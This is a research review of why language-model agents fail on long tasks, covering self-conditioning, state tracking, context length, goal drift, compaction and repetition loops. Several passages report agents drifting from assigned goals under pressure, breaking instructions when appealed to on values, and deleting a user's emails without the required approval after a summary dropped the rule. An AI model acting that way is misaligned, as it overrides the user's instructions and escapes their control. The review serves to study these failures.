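To find out whether self-conditioning also affects agents, Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had already annotated, drawn from three established tests. They looked for runs in which the agent kept repeating a mistake or misjudged its progress because of something it had written.

| Test | What the agent does | Failures that resemble self-conditioning |
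|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household tasks in a text-based world | 48% |
| WebShop | Finding products in a simulated online shop | 33% |
| GAIA | Answering questions with web search and other tools | 20% |

These percentages are rough estimates, because the researchers judged each case by reading it and didn't rerun any with a corrected history. An agent might repeat a bad search because it read its earlier ones, or because it would have produced the same search without them. The percentages are shares of failed runs, so they don't show how often self-conditioning happens overall.

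Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their main experiment is artificial. A model that can't keep a running total will probably struggle with long tasks, but one that can may still fail at real work, which involves many possible actions and more than one good plan. They also count only turns without a mistake, so a model gets no credit for correcting its errors. They describe self-conditioning as a behavior of current models that training might remove, not as a property of the transformer architecture.

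*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows a simpler way for an old error to survive. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, numbered a long series of records as it processed them. With its history unaltered, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one number in the history so that it was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it.

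Sinha and colleagues' measure would count all those later steps as correct, because the model added one to its previous number each time. So a model can continue correctly from a wrong number without becoming more error-prone. When Serval put the true count before each new message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

### When old output does no harm

Reading an error doesn't always lead a model to make another. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took problems that a model had solved, made one step of its written reasoning wrong, and had the model continue from there. The model still reached the right answer in 72% of cases, correcting the error along the way in 27% and never mentioning it in 45%. The model could already solve these problems, which makes recovery more likely.

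Thinking models' training also seems to improve their ability to recover from failures. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that they recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-tuned models on tasks that call for step-by-step work. But the ordinary models recovered more often on one test of logical reasoning.

In everyday conversations, models can often answer well without most of what they wrote earlier. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2, on later messages from real conversations, varying how much of the history they were given. When a one-sentence summary replaced each earlier reply, the answers were often as good as with the full history, and sometimes better. GPT-5 judged the answers, so the comparison depends partly on how one model rates them.

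In one of their examples, a user asked for code that groups data with one method, then asked for a different method. When the model could see its earlier code, it carried over a setting from the first method and introduced a bug. Without the earlier code, it wrote the new version correctly.

Deleting the whole conversation made the answers much worse because the model no longer had the user's earlier requests. About 36% of the later messages made sense on their own, but many others referred to something earlier, such as a list of references that the user wanted corrected. An agent halfway through a long job depends on its history even more, because that history may be the only record of the files it has changed and the fixes it has ruled out.

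## Does the model lose track of the goal and the state of the task?

An agent may also stall because it has lost track of what the user asked for or what it has already done. This could happen with any training objective. In the eight-file example, an agent with no record of its failed rounding fix would have good reason to try it again.

Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study that seems to fit this explanation. As conversations grew longer, coding agents increasingly reread files and repeated failed tool calls. But an agent could do this with its whole history in view, so the behaviour alone doesn't show that it has lost anything.

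### Following the cups

*State tracking* means working out something's current state from its starting state and a series of changes. Suppose three cups, A, B and C, stand in a row, and someone swaps them three times.

| Swap | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C |
| Left and middle | B | A | C |
| Middle and right | B | C | A |
| Left and middle | C | B | A |

To find cup A at the end, you have to account for the order of the swaps. If the first two swaps happened in the opposite order, A would be in the middle after them instead of on the right.

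A transformer has trouble doing this in a single pass. To produce each token, it runs the context through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens at once. A calculation that needs an earlier result can only happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps fit into one pass, however many swaps the context contains.

A model could use fewer layers by combining neighbouring swaps into pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps would take 10 rounds and a million would take 20. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while the number of layers is fixed. With three or four cups, shortcuts avoid this growth. With five, *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) cites proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision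 can't track the order over inputs of every length. The proofs assume TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a standard conjecture about computation.

Writing down intermediate steps relaxes the limit. If the model writes "B A C" after the first swap, the next pass can start from that arrangement and apply just one more swap. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that writing out steps carries information from the model's last layers back to its first. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can learn some state-tracking tasks this way.

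Written steps made a large difference in Lee's tests of Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model. The model read a series of rearrangements of five items and had to give the final order. With only two rearrangements, it answered 3 of 100 cases correctly without written steps and 96 of 100 with them. When it wrote out the steps, it still got the final order right in 24 of 25 cases with 64 rearrangements, but with 256 it got every step right in only one case out of four.

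A model of this size has dozens of layers, so the theoretical limit can't explain its failure on two rearrangements. The model usually repeated the latest rearrangement as its answer, so it probably hadn't learned to combine the two internally.

### What current models can track

Many tasks don't require this kind of calculation. If a program sets *x* to 4 and later to 2, a model only has to find the latest value. Transformers can reread their whole context, so they can often look up the state instead of working it out.

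Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, built a test called StateBench around such differences. They gave it to Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

| Kind of update | Example | Results |
|---|---|---|
| A value that never changes | *x* is 4 | Strong |
| A new value replaces the old one | *x* becomes 2 | Strong |
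| The new value depends on the old one | *x* goes up by 5 | Down to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens |
| Two values change places | *x* and *y* swap | Down to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens |

A model may score low because it ran out of output tokens, not because it lost track of the task. Lee reran part of StateBench with a limit of 16,384 output tokens. On 30 long problems of the third kind in the table, Opus 5.5 solved all 17 that it finished and reached the limit on the other 13. GPT-6 Sol reached the limit on only two of the same problems but solved just one of the 30. With four times the token limit and a higher reasoning setting, GPT-6 Sol solved four.

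In another test, Lee asked ten models to track, without tools, as many as 1,000 room swaps among five people. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave everyone's final room correctly in all five of the longest documents. Four other models got none of the five right, one because it ran out of space. Sonnet typically wrote about 28,000 tokens of reasoning for each of these documents, or about 28 tokens per swap.

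### Is there a ceiling at about 30 steps?

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that the transformer architecture imposes a much lower limit. They tested twelve models on puzzles that involve putting a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. For example, turning 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 into 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 has a depth of three.

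The models wrote out each swap and the order it produced. Accuracy fell below 50% at a depth between 19 and 31, depending on the model. On puzzles deeper than 20, the models succeeded 17–42% of the time by reasoning alone and 76–94% when they could call a solver.

Guo and colleagues suggest that a model's attention spreads more thinly as its written solution grows, so each step is riskier than the last. They assume that the chance of an error at step *i* is e₀ + g × i. The chance of getting through *d* steps without an error is then at most about:

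P = exp(−e₀d − gd²/2)

For GPT-4o, the researchers estimated e₀ at 0.02 and *g* at 0.001. At a depth of 30, a constant error rate of 0.02 would give 55% accuracy. The formula gives 35%, which is close to the model's actual 34%, but the researchers had chosen the two values to fit these same results.

The comparison with tools provides little evidence about state tracking. The puzzles require a model to choose the swaps and keep track of them, but the solver did both, so the model only had to call it and copy the answer.

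The evidence for an architectural ceiling comes from training one model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 5,000 solved puzzles. Its accuracy rose 6.2 percentage points on puzzles up to depth 10 but only 0.9 points on those deeper than 20. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the small model or the small training set could explain this. They also found that the 50% depth grew with the square root of a model's internal width, but they compared only four models, and parameter count explained the results equally well.

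The link to attention is uncertain too. The researchers estimate that the spreading they measured accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors that their formula needs. They attribute the rest to a change in attention that they didn't measure separately. When they cut the context of Llama-3.3-70B from 128,000 tokens to 8,000, the 50% depth only fell from 28 to 27. But the model's solutions averaged only about 1,400 tokens, so they would normally have fit in either context.

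Lee's results with newer models don't fit a ceiling of 19 to 31 steps. With five out of five documents correct, the true success rate could be as low as 55%, but even then it would fall to 50% only after more than 1,000 swaps. Lee's task was easier in one respect, because the models didn't have to choose the swaps. Still, GPT-5 had already kept a running total over more than 2,000 steps in experiments by Sinha and colleagues.

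Guo and colleagues ran some of the reasoning models at medium effort, and they describe the depths for reasoning models as lower bounds. Their results are useful measurements of models from 2024 and 2025 but don't establish a limit for transformers that can write out as many steps as they need.

### Information that is present but unused

A model may also fail to use a fact that is still in its context. *Lost in the Middle*, an early study, found that models used information in the middle of a long input less than information near the beginning or end. Later studies have measured how models perform as the input gets longer.

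*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents. When the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points, although one model didn't get worse. Most models also invented more answers about things the documents didn't contain. Llama 3.3 70B did so 42% of the time with the shorter context and 54% with the longer one.

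Performance can decline suddenly as the context grows. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that open Qwen models scored about 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 until the context reached about half of its 128,000-token limit. Their score then dropped to 0.30, even though the relevant information was still in the context.

In *AgentLongBench* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got much worse beyond 256,000 tokens, especially when they had to find an exact position in a log. Most of these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so current models may handle longer contexts.

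A model can handle a long context and still forget what a user wanted. *FronTalk* (2026) tested models on building websites through a conversation. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro forgot earlier requests even though they handled long contexts fairly well. Claude 4 Sonnet did better when the researchers limited its context, but it never matched its results from a single request.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the effect of context length from that of the number of steps. Nine models did tasks such as keeping account balances up to date, with one instruction per turn. They saw either the full history or a shortened version, in which the software showed them only the recent part and a record of the current state. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and about 50% with the shortened one.

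Shortening the context made the decline steeper, which is evidence against length as the main cause. But it may also have removed information the models needed. Mittal tested mostly old or small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The largest models that Sinha and colleagues tested lost almost no accuracy over 100 turns when their history contained no errors.

### Agents that drift from their goal

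*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it in a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions gave it a goal, such as minimising carbon emissions. Over 30 simulated quarters, it also read news reports and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as profit, but never ordered it to change its goal.

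The researchers measured what share of its budget the agent invested in line with its goal, both when it was under this pressure and when it wasn't. If the share fell from 80% without the pressure to 60% with it, the drift score was 0.2. In other runs, the agent had to pursue a temporary goal first and then switch back, and the researchers also checked whether it sold the stocks it had bought for the temporary goal.

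All four models drifted from their assigned goal. Under pressure, they scored from 0.51 to 0.93 when that goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. They drifted much less when the instructions called the assigned goal their "one and only goal" and told them to ignore the other. With those instructions, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. Agents drifted more after a longer temporary phase, and further tests suggested that they were partly copying patterns from their context.

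Newer models resist this pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

That changed when the models took over from a weaker agent. Menon and colleagues gave each model the transcript of a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, then let it continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. With thinking switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but didn't fully act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to that goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so when the transcript also included a long temporary phase.

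Most of the models in that last test recognised the new goal and spent new money on the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones, so they hadn't simply forgotten what to do. The HORIZON agent that correctly read an order total and then kept browsing failed in a similar way.

Unclear instructions caused some of the drift. GPT-5-mini returned fully to its goal only when the instructions stated that its budget included the stocks it already owned. In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the instructions after 15 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 adapted to the change with thinking turned on but ignored it with thinking turned off.

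Whether an agent keeps following its instructions may depend more on what it reads during the task than on how many steps it takes. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, and found that they broke their instructions more often when pressured with appeals to values such as privacy or security. The number of steps had a much less consistent effect.

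### Rules lost in a summary

Sometimes the harness removes information from the context. When the context gets too full, many harnesses replace it with a summary, a process called *compaction*. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the agent may have no record that it existed.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent cleaned up an email inbox but had to get the user's approval before deleting anything. Before compaction, which replaced the earlier context with a summary, the agent deleted no emails without approval in 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the rule. When the user repeated the rule after compaction, the number fell to 13. So having the rule in context helped, but the agent still didn't always follow it.

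*Governance Decay* (2026) tested seven models. They never broke a rule while it was in their full context, but they broke it in 30% of runs after the context was compacted into a summary once. One model, given a summary without the rule, broke it in 60% of runs. Adding the rule back to the same summary reduced violations to zero. This is strong evidence that the missing rule caused the violations, because the rest of the summary stayed the same.

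But an agent can break a rule and still make progress. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, yet benchmark scores barely changed. In real coding sessions, summaries often omitted instructions about how to work or what to leave alone, but were much better at keeping descriptions of what to build.

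Benchmarks may therefore underestimate the harm, because in real sessions a user's instructions often exist only in the conversation. But the stable scores also suggest that compaction isn't the main reason agents fail to finish benchmark tasks.

### How to tell lost information from poor training

A researcher could separate the two explanations by putting the missing information back. In the eight-file example, this could be a note before turn 6 saying that this rounding fix breaks another test. If the agent then tried something else, it had probably lost track. If it proposed the same fix again, missing information wouldn't be the reason. Missing information also doesn't explain why the star-graph models chose the first step at random, since they had every connection in view.

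Another way is to keep the training objective and change the architecture. Petty and colleagues trained small models to predict the next token on StateBench problems. Transformers didn't fully learn to follow swaps, even on problems as short as those in training. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent model that carries a running state from one token to the next, learned to follow them perfectly at those lengths, and one version also handled about ten times as many updates. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, found a similar difference when models learned from records of running code. This suggests that next-token training isn't the whole problem, because the recurrent models were trained that way too.

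The right architecture isn't enough, however. Petty and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model that combined both designs and was trained on general text. It did no better than chance at tracking swaps at any length. Its architecture could in principle track them, so its training must have been part of the problem.

Researchers could also change only the training, keeping the architecture and the available information the same. If an agent then stopped repeating its failed fix, its earlier training would be the more likely cause of the repetition. But the new training might have taught the agent to write down what it had tried. In that case, the agent would have stalled both because it needed a written record and because it hadn't learned to keep one.

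## Why do models repeat themselves instead of moving on?

An agent sometimes repeats a failed fix even though the record of the failure is still in its context. Researchers have long known about a simpler version of this problem, in which a model writes the same sentence over and over.

In 2020, Ari Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem by showing that models such as GPT-2 wrote bland, repetitive text when they nearly always took the most probable continuation. In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues investigated how the repetition takes hold. They trained a model about the size of GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia articles and had it continue other articles with greedy decoding. Given the start of an article about a crater on the Moon, it wrote one new sentence, then a sentence about the crater's location, then that same sentence again and again. Such repeats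 were rare in the human-written articles, at a rate of 0.02%.

Xu and colleagues then fed the model up to 100 copies of a single sentence and measured how probable each token was in each copy. For example, a model gives "oranges" a higher probability after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. One earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens. Further copies raised the probabilities more, until they levelled off. The effect appeared even with strings of random words, but it was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with, which greedy decoding tends to write.

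Small increases matter because a sentence has many tokens. Suppose a model has just written a ten-token sentence and samples each token at temperature 1. The table shows how long it would keep repeating the sentence if the probabilities stayed the same.

| Probability of each repeated token | Chance of repeating the whole sentence | Average number of repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 9 |
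| 0.999 | 99% | 99 |

With greedy decoding, the model would never stop in any of these cases, because the repeated token is always the most probable one.

### Attention heads that copy

Part of the explanation is that transformers learn to copy. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes heads that follow a simple rule:

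A B … A → B

An induction head makes token B more likely after token A if B followed A earlier in the text. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat on the mat".

This usually helps. It lets a model reuse an unfamiliar name correctly, and the paper gives evidence that induction heads play a major role in learning from examples in the context. But the rule works just as well on the model's own sentences, and every new copy adds another match.

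*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a theory that induction heads come to dominate the other heads' contributions to the output, making the next token almost certain. Induction heads may not fully explain repetition, however. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) looked for individual neurons that promote repetition in three models. In Gemma-2B, many of these neurons were in the same layers as the induction heads, but in Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-3B the layers didn't match well.

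The same repeated text can also come from different processes inside the model. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences. With greedy decoding, 82% of the continuations became repetitive. The researchers then gave the models two copies of the text the models had repeated, so that they would produce the same loop by continuing an obvious pattern.

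When the model began looping after an ordinary opening, its confidence was high from the first repeat, but when it was continuing a pattern, its confidence started low and rose over the next few repeats. Some attention heads contributed to both kinds of loop and others to only one. After an ordinary opening, the shared heads became fully active only around the second repeat. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that something other than copying can start a loop, and that copying contributes once there is enough repeated text to copy.

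Researchers also disagree about how much of the problem comes from the training text. Some have trained models on more and less repetitive text and found that repetition in the data causes repetition in the output. But Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, found large differences between models trained on the same text, so the training text can't be the only cause. The test started each model from 96 random pairs of tokens and kept adding the most probable next token, showing the model only the last two tokens each time. Pythia-160M ended up repeating one token forever from 43% of the starts, compared with 5% for GPT-Neo-125M. The test is narrow, though, because a few words of earlier text can change the result completely.

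### Loops in reasoning models

Repetition became less severe as models grew and instruction tuning improved, but it returned with reasoning models. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. Each model tried every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures.

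A response counted as looping only if the same string of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. A looser test, requiring only ten tokens and ten repeats, raised the rate for the model QwQ-32B from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the extra cases that were inspected were harmless, such as reusing an algebraic expression. The table gives the rates at temperature zero for two groups of models.

| Model | Parameters | Responses that looped |
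|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 4% |

Through distillation, the smaller OpenThinker3 models (the students) learned from solutions written by QwQ-32B (the teacher). A student that copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more often. The smallest student looped more than seven times as often, so Pipis and colleagues concluded that imperfect learning is a key cause of looping.

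Models also usually loop more on harder problems. The smallest OpenThinker3 model looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest 20 problems and 13% of its attempts at the easiest 20. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, then got stuck writing that they were about to present it in plain text.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) also reports fewer loops in larger models. It found that in many failed attempts at AIME problems, the model returned to steps it had already rejected. But in *Circular Reasoning* (2026), Duan, Pang and colleagues found no clear link between model size and looping. They wrote 700 problems designed to cause loops, including long divisions and logical paradoxes, and counted repeated digits separately from repeated statements.

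Their results for Qwen3 suggest one reason for the disagreement. The share of responses with repeated statements fell from 10% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 4% in the 32-billion-parameter model, but the share with repeated digits rose from 19% to 26%. A larger model may therefore be less likely to get stuck in an argument but no less likely to get stuck in a long calculation.

### When the way forward is hard to learn

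To see how imperfect learning turns into a loop, suppose a teacher has reached a difficult point in a proof. With probability 1 − *p*, it takes the step that moves the proof forward. With probability *p*, it takes an easy step back, such as restating the question. Across all problems, each of the *n* possible forward steps is right equally often. The student has learned to take the step back, but it can't identify the right forward step for the current problem.

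The student does best to split its probability equally among the forward steps. If it gives the step back a probability of *q*, each forward step gets (1 − q)/n, and its average training loss is:

L = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln((1 − q)/n)

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which means:

p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q)

The solution is q = p, so the student assigns the correct probability, *p*, to the easy backward step but only (1 − p)/n to each forward step.

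With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, the step back has a probability of 0.3 and each forward step has 0.7/5 = 0.14. The forward steps have a combined probability of 0.7, but greedy decoding takes the most probable step, so the student steps back. If the probabilities are the same when it returns to this point, it will step back every time. The teacher would never loop here under greedy decoding, because it gives the right forward step a probability of 0.7.

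Whether the student loops depends on the number of possible forward steps. With only two, each would get a probability of 0.35 and the student would move forward, though possibly in the wrong direction. With three, each would get 0.23 and it would loop. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, although the loop results from how the student divides its probability and doesn't require weighing any risks.

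They tested the idea on a modified star graph, the puzzle whose first step models had failed to learn from next-token training. They added a start node connected only to the centre, which had five arms leading outwards. In the training examples, each step had a 70% chance of moving towards the goal and a 30% chance of jumping back to the start. They trained a transformer with 85 million parameters on two million of these examples.

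At temperature zero, the model often went back and forth between the start and the centre. It reached the goal on only 5.5% of new graphs, while choosing an arm at random would have succeeded on 20%. (An error in how the researchers prepared the training data affected the first version of these experiments, so they retrained the models. The figures here are the corrected ones.)

On graphs with shorter arms, where the first step is easier to learn, the same model almost always reached the goal and didn't loop, but smaller models still looped. On a slightly harder set of these graphs, a two-layer model returned from the centre to the start about 10 times per graph, and a one-layer model about 53 times. This fits the finding that small reasoning models loop more, because a step that is easy for a large model may be too hard for a small one.

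### Choosing the same option again

A model can also loop when no single option is hard to learn. In another experiment, each training walk followed one of the five arms, picked at random, to its end. If it was the wrong arm, the walk returned to the start and followed another random pick from the same five. A perfect learner would give each arm a probability of 0.2.

The trained model gave each arm close to 0.2, with some slightly above and others slightly below. These small errors persisted from one visit to the next, so with greedy decoding the model kept returning to the same arms. In an average run, it visited its most-used arm about 12 times, and it reached the goal on only 44% of graphs.

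Copying its own earlier choices can't fully explain why the model repeats itself. Pipis and colleagues looked at the arm with the second-highest probability, which greedy decoding never takes. The same arm ranked second on consecutive visits 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the top arm. The model hadn't chosen the second-ranked arm on those visits, so some of the persistence must come from what it learned in training.

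Both problems can occur together. In a version with ten arms, the training walks chose the right arm half the time and otherwise chose one of four wrong arms. After the model tries a wrong arm and returns, it can recognise that arm from its history, and gives it the probability that each of those wrong arms had in training, 0.5/4 = 0.125. It can't tell the other nine apart, so each gets 0.875/9, or about 0.097, which makes the arm that just failed the most probable choice.

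This may be the closest a simple model comes to the agent that proposes the same rounding fix three times. With greedy decoding, the trained model did behave this way, visiting its most-used arm about 17 times on average and reaching the goal on 15% of graphs.

### Why loops become harder to leave

A loop that starts for either reason can strengthen itself. Pipis and colleagues examined two solutions in which the probability of the model's most likely next token rose towards 1 as it kept repeating the same text. Xu and colleagues had measured a similar effect with repeated sentences. It also resembles self-conditioning, where a model's earlier errors make new ones more likely.

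The researchers reproduced the effect by making one in every thousand training walks loop endlessly between the start and the centre. These loops were too rare to noticeably change the model's first few steps, but once the model had gone back and forth several times, the probability of it stepping back again rose towards 1.

A perfect predictor would do the same. In a normal walk, the probability of one trip to the centre and back is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the probability of five in a row is about 0.0004. This is lower than the 0.001 share of looping walks, so after five trips, the walk is more likely to be one of the loops, and the best prediction is another trip back. Even a small amount of highly repetitive text in the training data could have this effect in a language model.

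At a temperature of 0.2, the extra training loops raised the average number of returns to the start from about 6 to 34 on graphs where the training walks never tried a wrong arm. The success rate on those graphs fell from 20% to 10%.

Loops in real reasoning often begin before any text repeats. Duan, Pang and colleagues found that models first return to the same ideas in different words, often in sentences that start with "But" or "Wait". Once the wording also repeats, more and more of the model's attention goes to the repeated text. A detector based on the model's internal activity flagged about three-quarters of the loops made up of repeated statements, typically 40 or 50 sentences before the text began to repeat. But it also wrongly flagged 24–34% of normal solutions.

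### What a higher temperature does

Developers usually recommend running reasoning models at a fairly high temperature to avoid loops. The effect is easy to calculate for the student that has a 0.30 probability of stepping back and a 0.14 probability of taking each of five forward steps.

| Temperature | Chance of stepping back | Average steps back before moving forward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | never moves forward |
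| 0.2 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.9 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.4 |

At a temperature of 1, the student soon gets past the difficult point, but it still can't distinguish correct forward steps from wrong ones. Only one in five of its forward steps is correct at any temperature above zero.

Pipis and colleagues measured how efficiently a model reached the goal on graphs where the training walks sometimes tried a wrong arm, so the model could learn to go back and try another. At a temperature of 1, the model took 67.4 steps on average, while a perfect learner would take 24.6. The model reached the goal within the length limit on 72% of graphs, compared with nearly all for a perfect learner. The higher temperature removed most of the looping, but the model still needed many more attempts than a perfect learner to find the right arm.

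A higher temperature was enough to stop the loops when the model had only small errors in its choice among equal options. At a temperature of 1, it nearly always reached the goal and took 29.6 steps on average, compared with 29.9 in the training walks. So whether a higher temperature stops a loop depends on how much the model has failed to learn.

The real reasoning models showed a similar pattern. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops in the OpenThinker3 models, but their solutions were still much longer than their teacher model's. Some loops persist even at high temperatures, and Duan, Pang and colleagues still found repeated digits at a temperature of 1.

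A higher temperature can also make a model less accurate, because the model chooses unlikely tokens more often. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, published in July 2026, describes a way to reduce loops without raising the temperature. Liquid AI, a company that makes small models, found the token that started each loop and trained Qwen3.5-4B to prefer other tokens at that point. Under greedy decoding, the share of the model's responses that looped fell from 22.9% to 1%.

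Before this training, one of the company's own models scored better at higher temperatures. Afterwards, both models did best at temperatures close to zero. At least for these models, much of the benefit of a high temperature had come from avoiding loops, not from exploring more ideas.

### Training a model to try something new

Changing the training examples can prevent some loops without adding randomness. Pipis and colleagues returned to the graphs where the training walks chose among five equal arms, and made the walks favour untried arms. After one failed attempt, the probability of choosing the same arm again fell from 0.2 to 0.1, and the probability of choosing each untried arm rose to 0.225.

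A model trained on these walks reached the goal on every graph with greedy decoding and never visited the same arm twice. The small change in probability was enough to outweigh the model's persistent errors. In this puzzle, the model could easily recognise each option and tell whether it had already tried that option. The researchers didn't test the method on real mathematical solutions, where it is harder to tell whether an approach is new.

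Training greatly reduced repetition in one small reasoning model. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reports that, after learning from example solutions, the model looped on 15.0% of a set of typical prompts. Training it to prefer better responses over looping ones reduced this to 4.3%, and reinforcement learning with a penalty for repeated text reduced it to 0.4%. These figures don't show how many of the problems the model then solved, or how much of the last drop came from the penalty.

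### Do real models loop for the same reasons?

Pipis and colleagues looked for the same causes in two solutions by the smallest OpenThinker3 model. For the first, the model had to pair 12 letters into six two-letter words and calculate a probability. It counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept restating that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order.

The researchers cut the solution off just before the final loop and had the teacher continue it. With greedy decoding, the teacher avoided the loop in all five attempts. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained a useful idea, compared with one of the student's. This fits the explanation that the way forward was too hard for the student to learn.

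In the other solution, the model was counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake several times. This looks like the behavior of the model that keeps choosing the same arm. At a temperature of 0.7, the teacher corrected the mistake in all 50 of its continuations and the student corrected it in 19, so the correct step was probably also hard for the student.

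The student eventually got past this mistake but then got stuck listing the same sums. When the teacher continued from there, it also got stuck in all five greedy attempts. The long, repetitive text in its context may have influenced it.

These two examples fit the theory but are far too few to show how often each cause is responsible. The researchers can list every possible step on a graph, with its probability, but a written argument can continue in countless ways. Several causes may also act at once. The nine models were all open, with at most 32 billion parameters, and none is close to the best models of late 2026.

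Stronger commercial models already looped less in 2025. With thinking turned on, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 looped in about 5% of their responses to the problems designed to cause loops, compared with 15–62% for the open reasoning models. Nearly all the loops in those two models were repeated digits. The comparison isn't exact, because the commercial models ran with their default settings.

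### Loops in agents' actions

Agents can repeat actions as well as text, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when it played *Pokémon*. *TIDE* (2026) reports a loop ratio of 32% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct in the simple game FrozenLake. Larger models in the same family looped less. Tasks with more loops tended to go worse, but some tasks with few loops also went badly.

*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) found a similar relationship in an agent that moved joints to solve a physical problem. The agent succeeded less often when more of its trials contained a repeated sequence of at least three actions (correlation −0.69). Adding moderate noise to the agent's observations seemed to reduce the loops and improve its results, much as a higher temperature can help a model stop repeating text.

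Duan, Shieh and colleagues found in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents* that agents' actions became more predictable tens to hundreds of turns before the first loop. Adjusting the temperature in response reduced the share of looping runs from 13.7% to 8.2% for Qwen3-Coder-30B, and from 26.7% to 22.9% for a smaller model. Summarising the agent's history also reduced loops, but by slightly less.

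In other tests, however, summaries made loops more common. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) counted a loop whenever an agent repeated a tool call and got exactly the same result. One agent had to count groups of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same one each time, because it hadn't marked that server as visited.

Qwen3-8B looped in 29% of tasks when it could see its full history and in 57% when the harness began summarising the history at about 4,000 tokens. To find out why, the researchers took 300 points from runs with summaries and either kept or deleted the record of the agent's last completed call. The agent immediately repeated that call 3% of the time with the record and 49% of the time without it.

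Xu and colleagues found the opposite with sentences, where an earlier copy made another copy more likely. Simple copying therefore can't explain most of these repeated actions. Missing information explains many of them, but not all, because in a quarter of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in its context.

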